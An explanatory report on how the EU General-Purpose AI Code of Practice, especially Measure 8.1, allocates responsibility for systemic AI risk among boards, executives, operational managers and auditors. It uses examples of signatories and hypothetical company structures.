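# How the EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI divides responsibility for systemic risk inside a company

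## The Code of Practice and its rule on who answers for systemic risk

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary rulebook that companies can follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission published it on 10 July 2025. General-purpose AI models, such as those behind today's chatbots, can perform a wide range of tasks and be built into other firms' products. Two chapters of the rulebook, on transparency and copyright, apply to everyone who develops such models. The Safety and Security Chapter (from here on "the Code") applies only to the companies with the most advanced ones.

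The Code contains ten commitments, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces in full. Most cover how to identify models' risks and how to test, secure and report on models, but Commitment 8 covers the company itself. Under it, signatories commit to define who is responsible for managing systemic risk "across all levels of the organisation", give those people adequate resources, and promote a healthy risk culture. Measure 8.1 divides these responsibilities into four types: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance.

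The Measure is about a page long, and much of it needs interpreting. In October 2026 the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a report on how to read Commitment 8. It works from the literal wording, the surrounding law and the purpose of the rule, and it concentrates on Measure 8.1 "because the need for clarification is greatest here".

### Which companies carry the duties

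In the AI Act, a provider is a company that develops a general-purpose AI model and places it on the EU market. Every provider must produce some documentation and adopt a copyright policy. Providers of a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk" have considerably more obligations.

The AI Act defines systemic risk narrowly. Its definition, set out element by element in an appendix to the Code, has three parts: the risk must be specific to the high-impact capabilities of the most advanced models, it must have a significant impact on the EU market, and that impact must be able to spread at scale through the chain of firms and users that build on the model. A biased hiring tool that runs on an old model can do damage and still fall outside the definition, because the harm does not depend on frontier capabilities. Signatories (providers that have signed the Code) must examine four systemic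 risks in every case: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; humans losing control of a model; large-scale cyber-attacks; and harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour.

Under Article 51, as quoted in the *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025), a general-purpose model is classed as having systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, which the Commission can establish with benchmarks and other technical tools. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). By that measure, CSET (2025), a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, counted GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as systemic-risk models.

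Article 55(1) gives the providers of these models four duties:

- to evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave;
- to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level, including their sources", whether the risks come from the model's development, its release or its use;
- to track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises providers of general-purpose models;
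- to protect the model and its physical infrastructure against theft and attack.

These duties are unusual. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) compares the EU with nineteen other jurisdictions that host no frontier developer and finds that none of the nineteen imposes a binding evaluation duty on model developers. The sample excludes the United States and China, where most of the developers are.

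All four duties fall on the provider as a legal person. Article 55 does not specify who inside the company must carry them out. Recital 114 of the Act mentions accountability and governance processes as one example of how a provider might manage systemic risk, and in Commitment 8 the drafters tried to turn that example into something a regulator can check. The *Global AI Governance Overview* criticizes the Code for giving too little operational guidance on building a risk management system that works in practice. That criticism is aimed at the rules on risk tiers and thresholds. It applies less well to Measure 8.1, where the drafters even suggested job titles.

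The duties have applied since 2 August 2025. Enforcement began a year later, and models on the market before the duties took effect have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documentation (Article 91), run its own evaluations of a model (Article 92) and request corrective measures (Article 93), as Martino Lena describes in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* (2026).

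### Who wrote the Code, and who signed it

The AI Office ran the drafting but did not write the Code. According to *From Code to Compliance* (Soder and Prović, 2025), thirteen independent experts led the work, which involved more than a thousand participants and produced four versions. The experts who chaired the working groups on safety and security came from industry, academia and policymaking and worked on the text for nine months.

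On publication day, these Chairs and Vice-Chairs issued their own statement explaining that they had written the chapter on the assumption that only "about 5-15 providers" would come under the systemic risk duties. They reasoned that because the law defines systemic risk as specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, only companies at or near the frontier can create it.

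The compute threshold, however, is fixed, while training runs keep growing. The Chairs cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass 10^25 operations within a few years. They urged the Commission to raise the threshold, consider measures other than compute, or give providers a fast way to contest the classification. One provider can release many models, so hundreds of models need not mean hundreds of companies, but the number of providers would probably still grow well past fifteen if classification depended on the threshold alone.

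This matters for Commitment 8 because the model arrangement in Measure 8.1 suits a large company. It involves a board with committees, an executive who works only on risk, and an internal audit function, none of which a thirty-person firm has. The Code includes simpler options for small and medium enterprises (SMEs) and for small mid-cap enterprises (SMCs), the next size up, but a company that outgrows those categories faces the full arrangement.

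The Commission lists the signatories on its page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). In September 2026 the list had 21 names. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and Mistral AI. The other fourteen are Aleph Alpha, Cohere, Black Forest Labs, ServiceNow, WRITER, Bria AI, Pleias, LINAGORA, Almawave, Domyn, Fastweb, Dweve, AI Studio Delta and Open Hippo. A note below the list adds xAI, which signed only the Safety and Security Chapter. The April 2026 version of the list included a company named Accexible, which was no longer listed in September.

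The 22 signatories may not all have systemic-risk models, and they may not all have signed the Safety and Security Chapter. The Commission does not record which chapters 21 of them signed. Under the European Commission's *General FAQ* (2025), a provider can opt out of a chapter, and a provider with no systemic-risk model can sign the safety chapter voluntarily, in which case it specifies the models it will bring under it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI are clear cases of companies with systemic-risk models, because they develop models that the Chairs or CSET gave as examples.

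Meta announced in 2025 that it would not sign the Code, as CSET reported. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba were not among the signatories in September 2026.

### What a signature is worth in law

Article 55(2) of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets a provider rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance with the four duties until there is a harmonised standard, which is a technical standard that the European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. The Future of Life Institute's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* gives August 2027 or later as the expected date for those standards, so for now the Code is the main way to demonstrate compliance.

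A provider that complies with a harmonised standard gets a "presumption of conformity", which means the regulator must start by assuming that the provider meets the duties the standard covers. Adherence to a code brings no such presumption. The Code's own objectives, which Zacherl (2025) reproduces on the unofficial website *Code of Practice*, include the caveat that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act. CSET wrote in July 2025 that signatories would enjoy a presumption of conformity, which overstates the effect of signing and has probably confused people since.

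The Commission and the AI Board, which is made up of representatives of the member states, have confirmed that signing and following the Code is an adequate way for providers to demonstrate compliance with the Act. The Commission says it will focus its enforcement for signatories on whether they keep to the Code. A provider that doesn't sign has to report its measures to the AI Office and explain how they satisfy the Act, for instance with a gap analysis against the Code's measures. It may also face more requests for information and for access to its models. Signatories can withdraw at any time, and the AI Office will review the Code at least every two years and invite them to sign the new version.

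Measure 8.1 therefore has some effect even on a company that refused to sign the Code. Meta is not bound by Commitment 8, but if it writes a gap analysis, it will have to explain what it does in place of the Code's four responsibilities.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation of 8 July 2026, has since amended the Act. It entered into force on 27 July. According to the law firm Cooley (2026), its main changes are later deadlines for high-risk AI systems, new prohibited practices, and a range of clarifications and simplifications. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks the amendments in the text of the Act, so readers can use it to check the present wording of Article 55 and of Article 56 on codes of practice. In September 2026, the Commission still told providers on its website that they could rely on the Safety and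 Security Chapter to comply.

### The management body and its two functions

Measure 8.1 uses the term "management body", which comes from European company law and banking regulation. The Code's glossary defines it as a corporate organ, appointed under national law, with the power to perform executive and supervisory functions. The executive function is to set the organisation's strategy, objectives and overall direction and to manage it day to day. The supervisory function is to oversee and monitor the executives' decisions. National law determines whether different people within one body or distinct parts of the body perform these functions.

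Companies in the United States, Britain and Ireland usually have a single board, where the chief executive sits with outside directors who hold no job in the company. This board exercises the executive function when it adopts a strategy, and the supervisory function when its audit committee, made up of outside directors, questions the chief executive about a model release. So "the management body in its supervisory function" refers to something certain directors do, and the company may have no separate body with that name.

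A German stock corporation has two boards. The *Vorstand* (management board) runs the company, and the *Aufsichtsrat* (supervisory board) appoints and monitors the *Vorstand*'s members. German law forbids one person to sit on both. The Code's terms fit this structure easily because management and supervision belong to separate boards.

The definition fits US companies less well, because few of the people who handle their daily management sit on the board. The Code lists "Head of Research", "Head of Product" and "Vice President, Safety & Security Framework" as examples of members of the management body in its executive function, but a vice president would rarely be on the board of directors. The executive function is best read as including the senior executive team, whether or not its members are directors. The words "day-to-day management" in the glossary support that reading, though the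 words "appointed pursuant to national law" are harder to reconcile with it. This matters because several of the best-known signatories are American.

Wherever Measure 8.1 assigns oversight to the management body in its supervisory function, it also allows "another suitable independent body (such as a council or board)".

### How Measure 8.1 is built

The Measure lists responsibilities, lists the levels across which a company allocates them, and sets conditions that give the company a safe way to comply.

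It opens with the general duty. Signatories "will clearly define responsibilities for managing the systemic risks stemming from their models", and this includes four in particular:

- **Systemic risk oversight:** "Overseeing the Signatories' systemic risk assessment and mitigation processes and measures."
- **Systemic risk ownership:** "Managing systemic risks stemming from Signatories' models", which covers the assessment and mitigation processes and measures as well as the response to serious incidents.
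- **Systemic risk support and monitoring:** "Supporting and monitoring" those same processes and measures.
- **Systemic risk assurance:** "Providing internal and, as appropriate, external assurance" to the overseers about whether the processes and measures are adequate.

The wording uses "includes", and according to the glossary, "including" and its grammatical variants introduce a minimum set that can be extended. A company may therefore add a fifth responsibility but may not drop any of the four. Overseers, monitors and assurance providers all deal with processes and measures, while only the owners manage the risks themselves. If a model turns out to be more dangerous than the company can accept, the owners are primarily responsible, and the others answer for whether the processes and measures that should have caught the danger were sound.

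The list of levels follows. Signatories allocate the four responsibilities across five levels of their organisation, "as suitable for the Signatories' governance structure and organisational complexity":

1. the management body in its supervisory function, or another suitable independent body;
2. the management body in its executive function;
3. relevant operational teams;
4. internal assurance providers, such as an internal audit function, if available;
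5. external assurance providers, such as third-party auditors, if available.

This part of the Measure does not assign particular responsibilities to particular levels of the company, such as ownership to the executives or assurance to the auditors. The phrase "if available" also creates a small tension, because assurance is compulsory but having internal auditors is not. A company with no internal audit department must still find someone to provide the assurance.

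The matching comes in the third part, through what can be called the presumption of fulfilment. Measure 8.1 "is presumed to be fulfilled" if a signatory, "as appropriate for the systemic risks stemming from their models", meets all of four conditions, one for each responsibility. The text does not spell out who does the presuming, but the AI Office is the body that assesses adherence. In brief, the conditions are these:

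- A committee of the management body in its supervisory function, or one or more independent bodies, holds the oversight.
- Executives who also run the activities that may create the risk, such as research and product development, hold the ownership and pass parts of it down to operational managers.
- At least one executive who is not responsible for those activities holds the support and monitoring, which here expressly takes in conducting risk assessments.
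- A suitable party, such as a Chief Audit Executive, holds the assurance, with backing from an internal audit function or its equivalent and from outsiders where appropriate.

The Code has lighter versions of oversight, support and monitoring, and assurance for SMEs and SMCs. It has no lighter version of ownership, presumably because even the smallest company has someone who runs its research.

The table shows where the conditions place each responsibility. An empty cell means the conditions assign no responsibility there, not that they forbid one.

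| Responsibility | Supervisory function or independent body | Executive function | Operational teams | Internal assurance providers | External assurance providers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A committee or independent body; in an SME or SMC, one member may be enough | | | | |
| Ownership | | Executives who run research, product or similar activities | Managers of specific research domains or products | | |
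| Support and monitoring | | At least one executive outside research and product | | | |
| Assurance | Receives the assurance; in an SME or SMC, carries out periodic assessments itself | | | A Chief Audit Executive or similar, with an audit function | Added where appropriate |

A company does not need four departments to cover the four rows. Ownership is spread over at least two levels and normally several departments, because the heads of research and product each own the risks of their own activities. Oversight belongs to a committee that may meet a few times a year. Part of the assurance can come from people outside the company.

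One department can also contribute to more than one responsibility. For example, a security department might guard the files containing a model's weights, the learned numbers that anyone would need to run a copy. This is a mitigation, and the product head who owns the risk has to make sure that it is good enough. If the department also checks whether engineers follow the access rules, that is monitoring, for which it answers to the risk executive. Measure 8.1 doesn't require the company to split the department, but the company does have to define who answers for each task.

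The conditions explicitly forbid only one combination of roles. The executive in charge of support and monitoring "must not also be responsible" for core business activities that may produce systemic risk. Elsewhere, the separation of roles follows from the positions of the people who hold them, or from words such as "independent" and "appropriate".

If a company meets all four conditions, the AI Office treats Measure 8.1 as fulfilled. This is one of three Measures under Commitment 8, and the Code has ten commitments. A company that also keeps the other commitments can cite its adherence when it has to show compliance with Article 55. Adherence is not conclusive evidence, however, so the Commission can still find that the company has broken the Act. The presumption that Measure 8.1 is fulfilled is a rule of the Code, and it differs from the presumption of conformity that harmonised standards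 carry under the Act. A company that organises itself differently does not automatically breach the Measure, but it has to argue that it meets the general duty.

The presumption for Measure 8.1 does not cover Measure 8.2, which concerns the staff, money, access to information and knowledge, and computing power given to the people who hold the four responsibilities. If a company appointed a Chief Risk Officer who met the condition on support and monitoring, but refused that officer the computing power to run evaluations, it would keep the presumption for Measure 8.1 and breach Measure 8.2. Measure 8.3, on risk culture, gives examples of healthy signs, including anonymous surveys in which staff say they feel comfortable raising concerns, and no retaliation against people who inform the authorities about systemic risks.

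### Where the allocation is written down

Signatories produce two main documents under the Code. The Safety and Security Framework describes how the company manages systemic risk in general, including when it evaluates its models, what level of risk it accepts, and what it will do when a model reaches a higher risk tier. The Safety and Security Model Report covers one model and gives the company's reasons for considering that model's systemic risks acceptable. The company sends the Model Report to the AI Office by the time the model goes on the market, or up to 15 business days later if it is acting in good faith and sends an interim version first.

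Measure 1.1 requires the Framework to describe how the company allocates responsibility for assessing and mitigating systemic risk under Commitment 8. The Framework must be in place no later than four weeks after the company notifies the Commission that it has a systemic-risk model, and no later than two weeks before that model goes on the market. The company must send the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of the Framework's approval.

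Signatories also have to keep the Framework current. Every update needs a version number, a date and a changelog that explains what changed and why. If a company moves its safety evaluators from the risk executive to the head of research, and its Framework described the old arrangement, the AI Office should be able to see the change in the changelog. How much it can see depends on how detailed the original description was. Measure 1.1 requires only a "high-level description" of the risk processes in general, and it sets no level of detail for the allocation of responsibility.

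The public sees much less. Signatories publish a summary of the Framework only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks", and they may remove sensitive commercial information from it. CSET criticised that limit in 2025 because it leaves outsiders little to scrutinise. Martino Lena similarly complains that companies decide for themselves what counts as safe and when to stop testing, and that nobody compels them to disclose those choices as decisions. This is only partly right for signatories, who must keep track of the "key decisions" in their risk assessment and mitigation under Measure 10.1 and show them to the AI Office on request. With that record and the Framework, the AI Office could connect a decision to the person who was supposed to answer for it. But it has to ask for the record first, and the public has no right to request it.

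## Oversight by the board or an independent body

An overseer inside the company could read the record of key decisions that signatories keep for the AI Office, without waiting for a regulator to ask. The general duty in Measure 8.1 leaves the company a lot of room in choosing who oversees its risk processes and measures. To benefit from the presumption of fulfilment, however, the company must have assigned oversight either to "a specific committee of the management body in its supervisory function", such as a risk committee or an audit committee, or to "one or multiple suitable independent bodies", such as councils or boards.

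Judging by the examples, "specific" means a particular committee with this task in its mandate, though the committee can have other work as well. An audit committee, for example, is a board-level committee that oversees the organisation's audit function, according to a peer review of risk governance by the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation among the major economies. A company that picks its audit committee should therefore extend the committee's written mandate to systemic risk, and it will probably need to add someone who can follow an argument about model evaluations. The advantage of an audit committee is that it already deals with auditors and is used to asking for evidence. A risk committee is a more obvious fit, but many companies outside finance don't have one.

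If the full board oversees systemic risk without a committee, the presumption does not apply and the company has to rely on the general duty. It should be able to do so, because the Measure's list of levels starts with the board in its supervisory function.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks (2025)* gives some idea of current practice. It scores the frameworks of twelve providers, rating board committees separately from oversight bodies outside the board. Three providers had oversight by a board-level risk committee. At OpenAI, for example, the committee can require reports and the board can reverse decisions. Only Anthropic had a clear oversight body outside the board.

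These numbers are low, but they don't necessarily mean that companies fail to meet the Code. The study looked for a board committee that oversees all decisions involving risk, which is more than Measure 8.1 requires. A company could also have a committee that it doesn't mention in its published framework.

### What the overseer does, and what the Code leaves open

The presumption refers to "systemic risk management processes and measures", and Commitment 1 uses the same phrase for the contents of the Framework. The overseer would therefore naturally start by checking whether the processes in the Framework are sound and whether the company follows them. The word "management" also seems to cover the response to serious incidents, which Measure 8.1 counts as part of managing systemic risk.

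Commitment 8 also has the management body in its supervisory function, or another suitable independent body, receive assurance from auditors and others. Under Measure 8.2, management bodies oversee the allocation of resources to the people responsible for systemic risk.

Measure 8.2 gives oversight of resources only to management bodies, so a company that hands risk oversight to an outside council still needs its own board to oversee resources. If the council finds that the evaluation team is too small, it has to persuade the board to act. The Code also lets assurance go to the board "or" to another independent body. Read literally, this allows a company to have a council oversee the risk processes while the auditors report only to the board. The council would then never see the findings, so a sensible company will send them to whichever body oversees the risk processes.

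The Code doesn't specify how often the oversight body must meet, but its other deadlines give a rough guide. Signatories update the Model Report for their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, so a committee that met once a year would often rely on outdated information. Deadlines for reporting incidents are shorter. A company has two days to file an initial report if its model has led to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of model weights. The executives who own the risk manage the response, and the overseer need not sign the report, but an overseer who first hears of the incident at the next quarterly meeting can do little to influence the response.

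The Code does not expressly require overseers to have expertise either. EU banking law is much more detailed. Under the Capital Requirements Directive, the members of a significant bank's risk committee must have the knowledge to understand and monitor the bank's risk strategy, and the overseers decide what risk information they receive, in what format and how often. The Code comes closest to this in Measure 8.2, which lists "access to information and knowledge" among the resources that companies must allocate. On that basis, a committee without a machine-learning specialist could ask for money to hire its own advisers.

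Measure 8.2 is also the overseer's best basis for claiming access to documents, although it does not list any. Other Measures already require the Model Reports, the Framework's changelog and the record of key decisions, so the company can share them with the overseer with almost no extra work. The Code does not require the overseer to approve releases. Measure 10.1 lists "processes, measures, and key decisions" as separate items, which suggests that overseeing processes and measures does not automatically include overseeing each decision.

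The most serious omission is that Measure 8.1 does not expressly give the overseer the power to order a change when it finds a fault. The glossary offers only weak support for reading that power as implicit. It describes the supervisory function as "overseeing and monitoring executive decision-making", which could suggest that overseeing means more than monitoring, but legal texts often pair near-synonyms. The omission matters less for a board, which can usually replace the chief executive, than for a council, which has only the powers that the company gives it.

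A company can fill these gaps in its Framework. METR (2025), a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, has published a template Framework based on the Code that covers resources, risk culture and readiness for serious incidents in one chapter. It would make sense for the overseer's mandate to cover all three, along with meeting dates and rights to information.

### What "independent" means

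The Code does not define "independent". Its glossary, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, defines only "independent external", a term the Code uses for outside evaluators. To qualify, a person must have "no financial, operational, or management dependence on the Signatory" or on its subsidiaries or associates, and the company must have no control over the person's conclusions. The definition mentions contractual safeguards and conflict-of-interest policies as ways to secure this.

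On a narrow reading, an overseeing body only needs to be independent of the executives whose work it oversees, so its members may draw fees from the company and own its shares. On a broad reading, the body must be independent of the company itself, roughly as an independent external evaluator is.

The wording favours the narrow reading of "independent". The drafters had a strict term available and did not use it here. They also wrote "the management body in its supervisory function or another suitable independent body", and the word "another" implies that the supervisory side of a board already counts as independent. Outside directors draw fees and often hold shares, so this kind of independence can hardly rule out receiving money from the company. Measure 8.3 also refers to the "sufficient independence" of staff, whom the company pays. The Basel Committee's governance guidelines for banks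 similarly define a board by its relation to the managers, as "the body that supervises management", whatever structure national law gives it.

The argument for the broad reading is based on the Code's purpose. In one of its recitals, signatories recognise that all Measures should be interpreted in light of the objective of assessing and mitigating systemic risks. Pressure to release a model early often comes from investors as much as from executives, and council members who own shares feel the same pressure. By law, directors also have duties, can normally obtain company information, and vote on who runs the company. Council members have none of these protections by default, so it may be reasonable to ask them to have more distance from the company.

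Somebody has to pay the council, so the broad reading, taken literally, would exclude most councils that a company could set up. It would also hold a council to a stricter standard than the board committee it replaces.

The European Commission's October 2026 report on Commitment 8 compares the commitment with best practice in other safety-critical industries, draws on two general principles of EU law, and turns this analysis into a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1. The first principle, *effet utile* (roughly, "practical effect"), favours the reading that lets a rule achieve its purpose. Under the second, proportionality, a burden should not go beyond what the purpose requires. Applied to the word "independent", *effet utile* supports some protection against pressure from the company, and proportionality counts against a ban on paying council members.

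The narrow reading therefore seems right about money, but it should be combined with the second half of the glossary's definition, freedom from control over conclusions. If the chief executive can dismiss council members after an unwelcome report, the council isn't independent even of the executives. Fixed terms and a rule that only the outside directors can remove a member would solve most of this problem.

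Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust would do well on money and control under either reading, because its trustees hold no equity in the company and can elect members of its board. But electing directors is different from overseeing risk processes. To use the trust for the presumption, Anthropic would have to assign that oversight to the trustees and give them the information to carry it out.

### Three hypothetical companies

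The condition on oversight does not expressly forbid a company with a single board from putting its chief executive on a five-member risk committee. The company's lawyers would point out that the drafters wrote an express ban only for the risk executive.

However, the committee has to belong to the management body "in its supervisory function". A chief executive on the committee would be an executive director, which the Financial Stability Board defines as a board member who also has management responsibilities, and he would be overseeing his own decisions. EU banking law bars executives from the risk committees of significant banks. If an executive held one of the committee's five votes, the company might persuade the AI Office that it meets the general duty, but it could not count on the presumption. If the chief executive chaired the committee or set its agenda, the presumption should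 fail.

A simple remedy is for the chief executive to attend to answer questions and leave before the committee deliberates. OpenAI made a similar change in September 2024, when its chief executive, Sam Altman, left the Safety and Security Committee. He had been a member since the company created it that May, and after he left, only outside directors sat on it.

The outside council has no right to information. If a council consisted of five well-known scientists who owned no shares, took no fees and met twice a year to hear a presentation from the head of research, it would satisfy even the broad reading of "independent", but it would depend entirely on the head of research for what it knew about the company's models.

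This arrangement breaches Measure 8.2 if the scientists do not get the information they need. The company probably also loses the presumption under Measure 8.1, because an independent body has to be "suitable". The glossary doesn't define that word, but it defines "appropriate" as "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose". A council can't oversee the risk processes without information about them. The condition on the risk executive doesn't use such a word, so giving that executive too few resources breaches only Measure 8.2.

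The company has a better argument if, in practice, executives show the council everything it asks for, but they could stop when the questions became awkward. A written right to request documents, and to question the risk executive and the auditors without other executives present, would remove most of the doubt.

Large groups often develop and sell models through subsidiaries. Google, for example, belongs to Alphabet. A subsidiary could be the provider that signed the Code and have a board of three executives, while the only risk committee is at the parent company.

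If the Code's words apply to the legal entity that signed, the subsidiary can't use the committee route, because the parent's committee isn't a committee of the signatory's management body. The subsidiary could instead present the parent's committee as a "suitable independent body". On the narrow reading of "independent", this can work if the subsidiary's executives don't sit on the committee. On the broad reading it looks weak, because the subsidiary's profits flow to the parent whose directors make up the committee. Measure 8.1 allocates responsibilities across levels of the "organisation", but it plainly allows outside councils, so the parent's committee shouldn't be excluded just because the parent may not be part of the subsidiary's organisation.

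Whether the committee is suitable matters more. A group risk committee may spend its meetings on currency exposure and lawsuits, and it may have no formal right to the subsidiary's documents. The condition also requires the company to have assigned the responsibility, so it is not enough that a committee exists higher up in the group. The subsidiary's board should adopt a resolution naming the committee, and the parent should add systemic risk to the committee's mandate. The two companies should also agree in writing on access to the subsidiary's staff and records. The duty under Measure 8.2 to oversee resources stays with the signatory's own management body, so here three executives would be overseeing the allocation of resources they control. A subsidiary in this position would benefit from appointing at least one outside director.

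After OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, its Safety and Security Committee remained a committee of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, which appoints the directors of the commercial company. If the company relies on this committee for Measure 8.1, its Framework should explain how the committee gets information from the company and what happens when the Foundation's board and the company's board disagree.

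## Ownership by executives and operational managers

Under Measure 8.1, systemic risk ownership means managing the risks themselves, the processes for assessing and mitigating them, and "the response to serious incidents". Overseers check whether the company's processes are sound.

Under Measure 1.2, the company identifies a model's systemic risks, analyses each one and determines whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds mitigations and repeats the process. The owner has to make sure this happens and act on the result, but doesn't have to do the testing. Under the presumption of fulfilment, the risk executive conducts the risk assessments. This is compatible with the owner's duty to manage the assessment processes if the owner gives the assessors the model and enough time, then changes the model or holds it back when the results are bad.

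Incident response requires a series of reports. The company must send an initial report within ten days if a model's involvement led to a death, and within fifteen if it led to serious harm to someone's health. The report covers the chain of events and what the company has done or plans to do about it. The company then sends updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of the resolution. The final report contains a root cause analysis, including a description of the model's outputs. The people who built the model or product are the most likely to be able to reconstruct what happened and why, but only if they kept records from the start. According to one of the Code's recitals, the relevant information is "often dispersed and may be lost" by the time a company learns of an incident.

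The presumption's condition on ownership doesn't mention incidents, so a company might claim the presumption without putting anyone in charge of responding to them. That would be strange, because the general duty lists incident response under ownership and none of the other conditions covers it. The company should still put someone in charge of incident response.

### Who can be an owner

To qualify for the presumption, a company must assign ownership to "suitable members of the management body in its executive function" who also run the activities that may create the risk, such as a Head of Research or a Head of Product. These executives must in turn assign "lower-level responsibilities" to operational managers. Companies that use the three-lines model call the people who run risky activities the first line.

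The Code names research and product development only as examples, so other managers could also be owners, such as a head of infrastructure who decides which teams may run an unreleased model or a head of sales who decides which customers get a version with fewer safeguards.

In a large company, having the chief executive as the only owner shouldn't be enough, because the condition requires "suitable" executives and a chief executive can rarely follow individual training runs. Read literally, though, the condition would allow it, since a chief executive is responsible for every activity in the company.

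### The argument for placing risk with those who create it

The Code doesn't give reasons for this rule. The case for it goes roughly like this:

1. The people who run an activity know it best.
2. They control it.
3. They will invest too little in safety if someone else carries the risk.
4. So the company should make them responsible for the risk.

The people who run an activity know it best, but this is less true of its dangers. A head of research knows what data went into a model and how it behaved during training. Judging whether the model's answers would help someone make a pathogen takes biologists, who may work elsewhere in the company or outside it. People can also get used to a risk that they see every day. So the researchers' knowledge is a reason for them to own the risk only if they listen to specialists.

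The claim about control seems to me the strongest of the three supporting the argument, if "control" means the power to change the model or its release. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) gives filtering the training data and staging access to the model as examples of safety mitigations. Researchers filter data and product managers stage access, so a safety department that owned the risk could only ask them to act.

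*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, applies similar reasoning to whole organisations. The experts gave developers of general-purpose models a median responsibility rating of 4 or 5 out of 5 on nearly all of its 24 risks. One expert explained that developers decide a model's design and its critical settings. The survey didn't compare roles inside a company. It also defined responsibility partly as capability and causal influence, so the ratings aren't independent evidence that control is the right test.

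The claim about investment depends on incentives. If the Head of Product gets the credit for every launch and a safety department gets the blame for every accident, the Head of Product has little reason to invest in precautions. Making the Head of Product the owner of the risk changes this only if ownership has consequences, and the Code doesn't attach any. It comes closest in Measure 8.3, which lists incentives that "discourage excessive systemic-risk-taking" as a sign of a healthy risk culture. Even an owner who could lose their job after a disaster would bear only a tiny part of the harm, because most of the victims would be outside the company. The claim is therefore a good reason not to leave the risk with a separate department, but it doesn't show that owners will take enough care.

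Companies also reward executives and operational managers for speed, which is an obvious objection to making them responsible for systemic risk. In its filing for a stock market listing, Anthropic told investors that using its AI model, Claude, internally was "continuously accelerating our pace of development and further strengthening our leadership position" (Rai, *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*). Anthropic also acknowledged in the filing that using AI to build later generations of models could pose a considerable safety risk. A research head at any company with that strategy has a reason to read an ambiguous test result favourably.

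The Code leaves ownership with executives and operational managers and adds people with different incentives: a risk executive who is not allowed to also run research or product, and assurance providers who report to the overseers. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) similarly recommends managing development and testing separately, so that testers can correct the developers' course. If an owner misreads a result, the others should notice, as long as they see the same evidence.

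It only partly answers the objection, though. Measure 8.1 doesn't expressly give the risk executive or the auditors a veto, so the owner can hear their criticism and go ahead anyway. Owners may also take less care because they know that someone else is checking. A company could deal with the incentive more directly, for instance by paying the Head of Product's bonus only if the evaluations were finished before launch.

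### What operational managers do

Operational managers oversee parts of the activities that produce systemic risk, "e.g. specific research domains or specific products". In a research domain, the operational manager could be the person who runs the team that trains a model to write and run software. That manager would own the part of the cyber-attack risk that comes from this training. Their job would include deciding whether to keep malicious code out of the training data, having the model tested after each training phase, and pausing the work if the results are worse than expected.

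For a product such as a coding assistant, the risk owner could be the product manager. This person decides who can use the assistant and what it may do on users' computers, watches for misuse, and tracks near misses. If something goes wrong at night, the product manager or a deputy should be able to switch off a feature without waiting for the Head of Product.

METR's template lists points at which a company should run at least a quick evaluation. Most of these points coincide with a decision that a manager already makes. The right-hand column below only illustrates who that manager could be.

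| Trigger for an evaluation | Possible owner |
|---|---|
| Effective compute doubles during training | Manager of the main training run |
| A later training phase ends | Manager of that phase |
| New teams get access to the model | Manager of the internal platform |
| The model gets new tools or abilities | Manager of the product or research project that adds them |
| The company starts using the model to run significant internal operations | Manager of those operations |

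Under the Code, executives remain responsible for managing systemic risks when they assign tasks to managers. They pass down only "lower-level" parts of that responsibility.

The Code adds that "there may be a cascading responsibility structure", depending on how complex the organisation is, but doesn't define the term. It most likely means that managers can pass parts of their responsibility further down. A Head of Research might assign all training after the main run to one manager, who assigns the training of coding agents to a team lead. Each would still answer to the person above for everything assigned to them.

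Extra layers are optional, but the presumption requires executives to have delegated some responsibility to operational managers. A thirty-person company may have only one or two operational managers, and that should be enough. Its size doesn't exempt it from delegating, because the Code has no lighter ownership requirements for small companies.

The Code also doesn't specify what managers must refer back up the chain of delegation. The Framework's risk tiers could be used to limit what they decide alone. A team lead could carry on while a model stays within its current tier, but would have to refer the decision upwards once a test suggested that the model was approaching the next one. Without such a limit, a long chain can do harm, because every manager who passes on a warning can also tone it down.

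### A model that stays inside the company

Suppose a company trains a model more capable than any it sells, and only its own researchers use it. The model has no product manager, and the Head of Product is not involved with it.

An internal model still needs an owner. Measure 1.1 requires the Framework to take into account the models that signatories are "developing, making available on the market, and/or using". According to Commission guidelines that METR quotes in its template, a model's lifecycle begins at the start of the large pre-training run, long before any release. However, the Code ties the full risk assessment mainly to placing the model on the market, so an internal model might only ever get lighter evaluations, and someone has to decide whether those are enough.

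The Head of Research is the obvious choice for executive owner, because the research department built the model and uses it. The manager of the internal platform could serve as the operational manager and control which teams get access and which tools the model can use.

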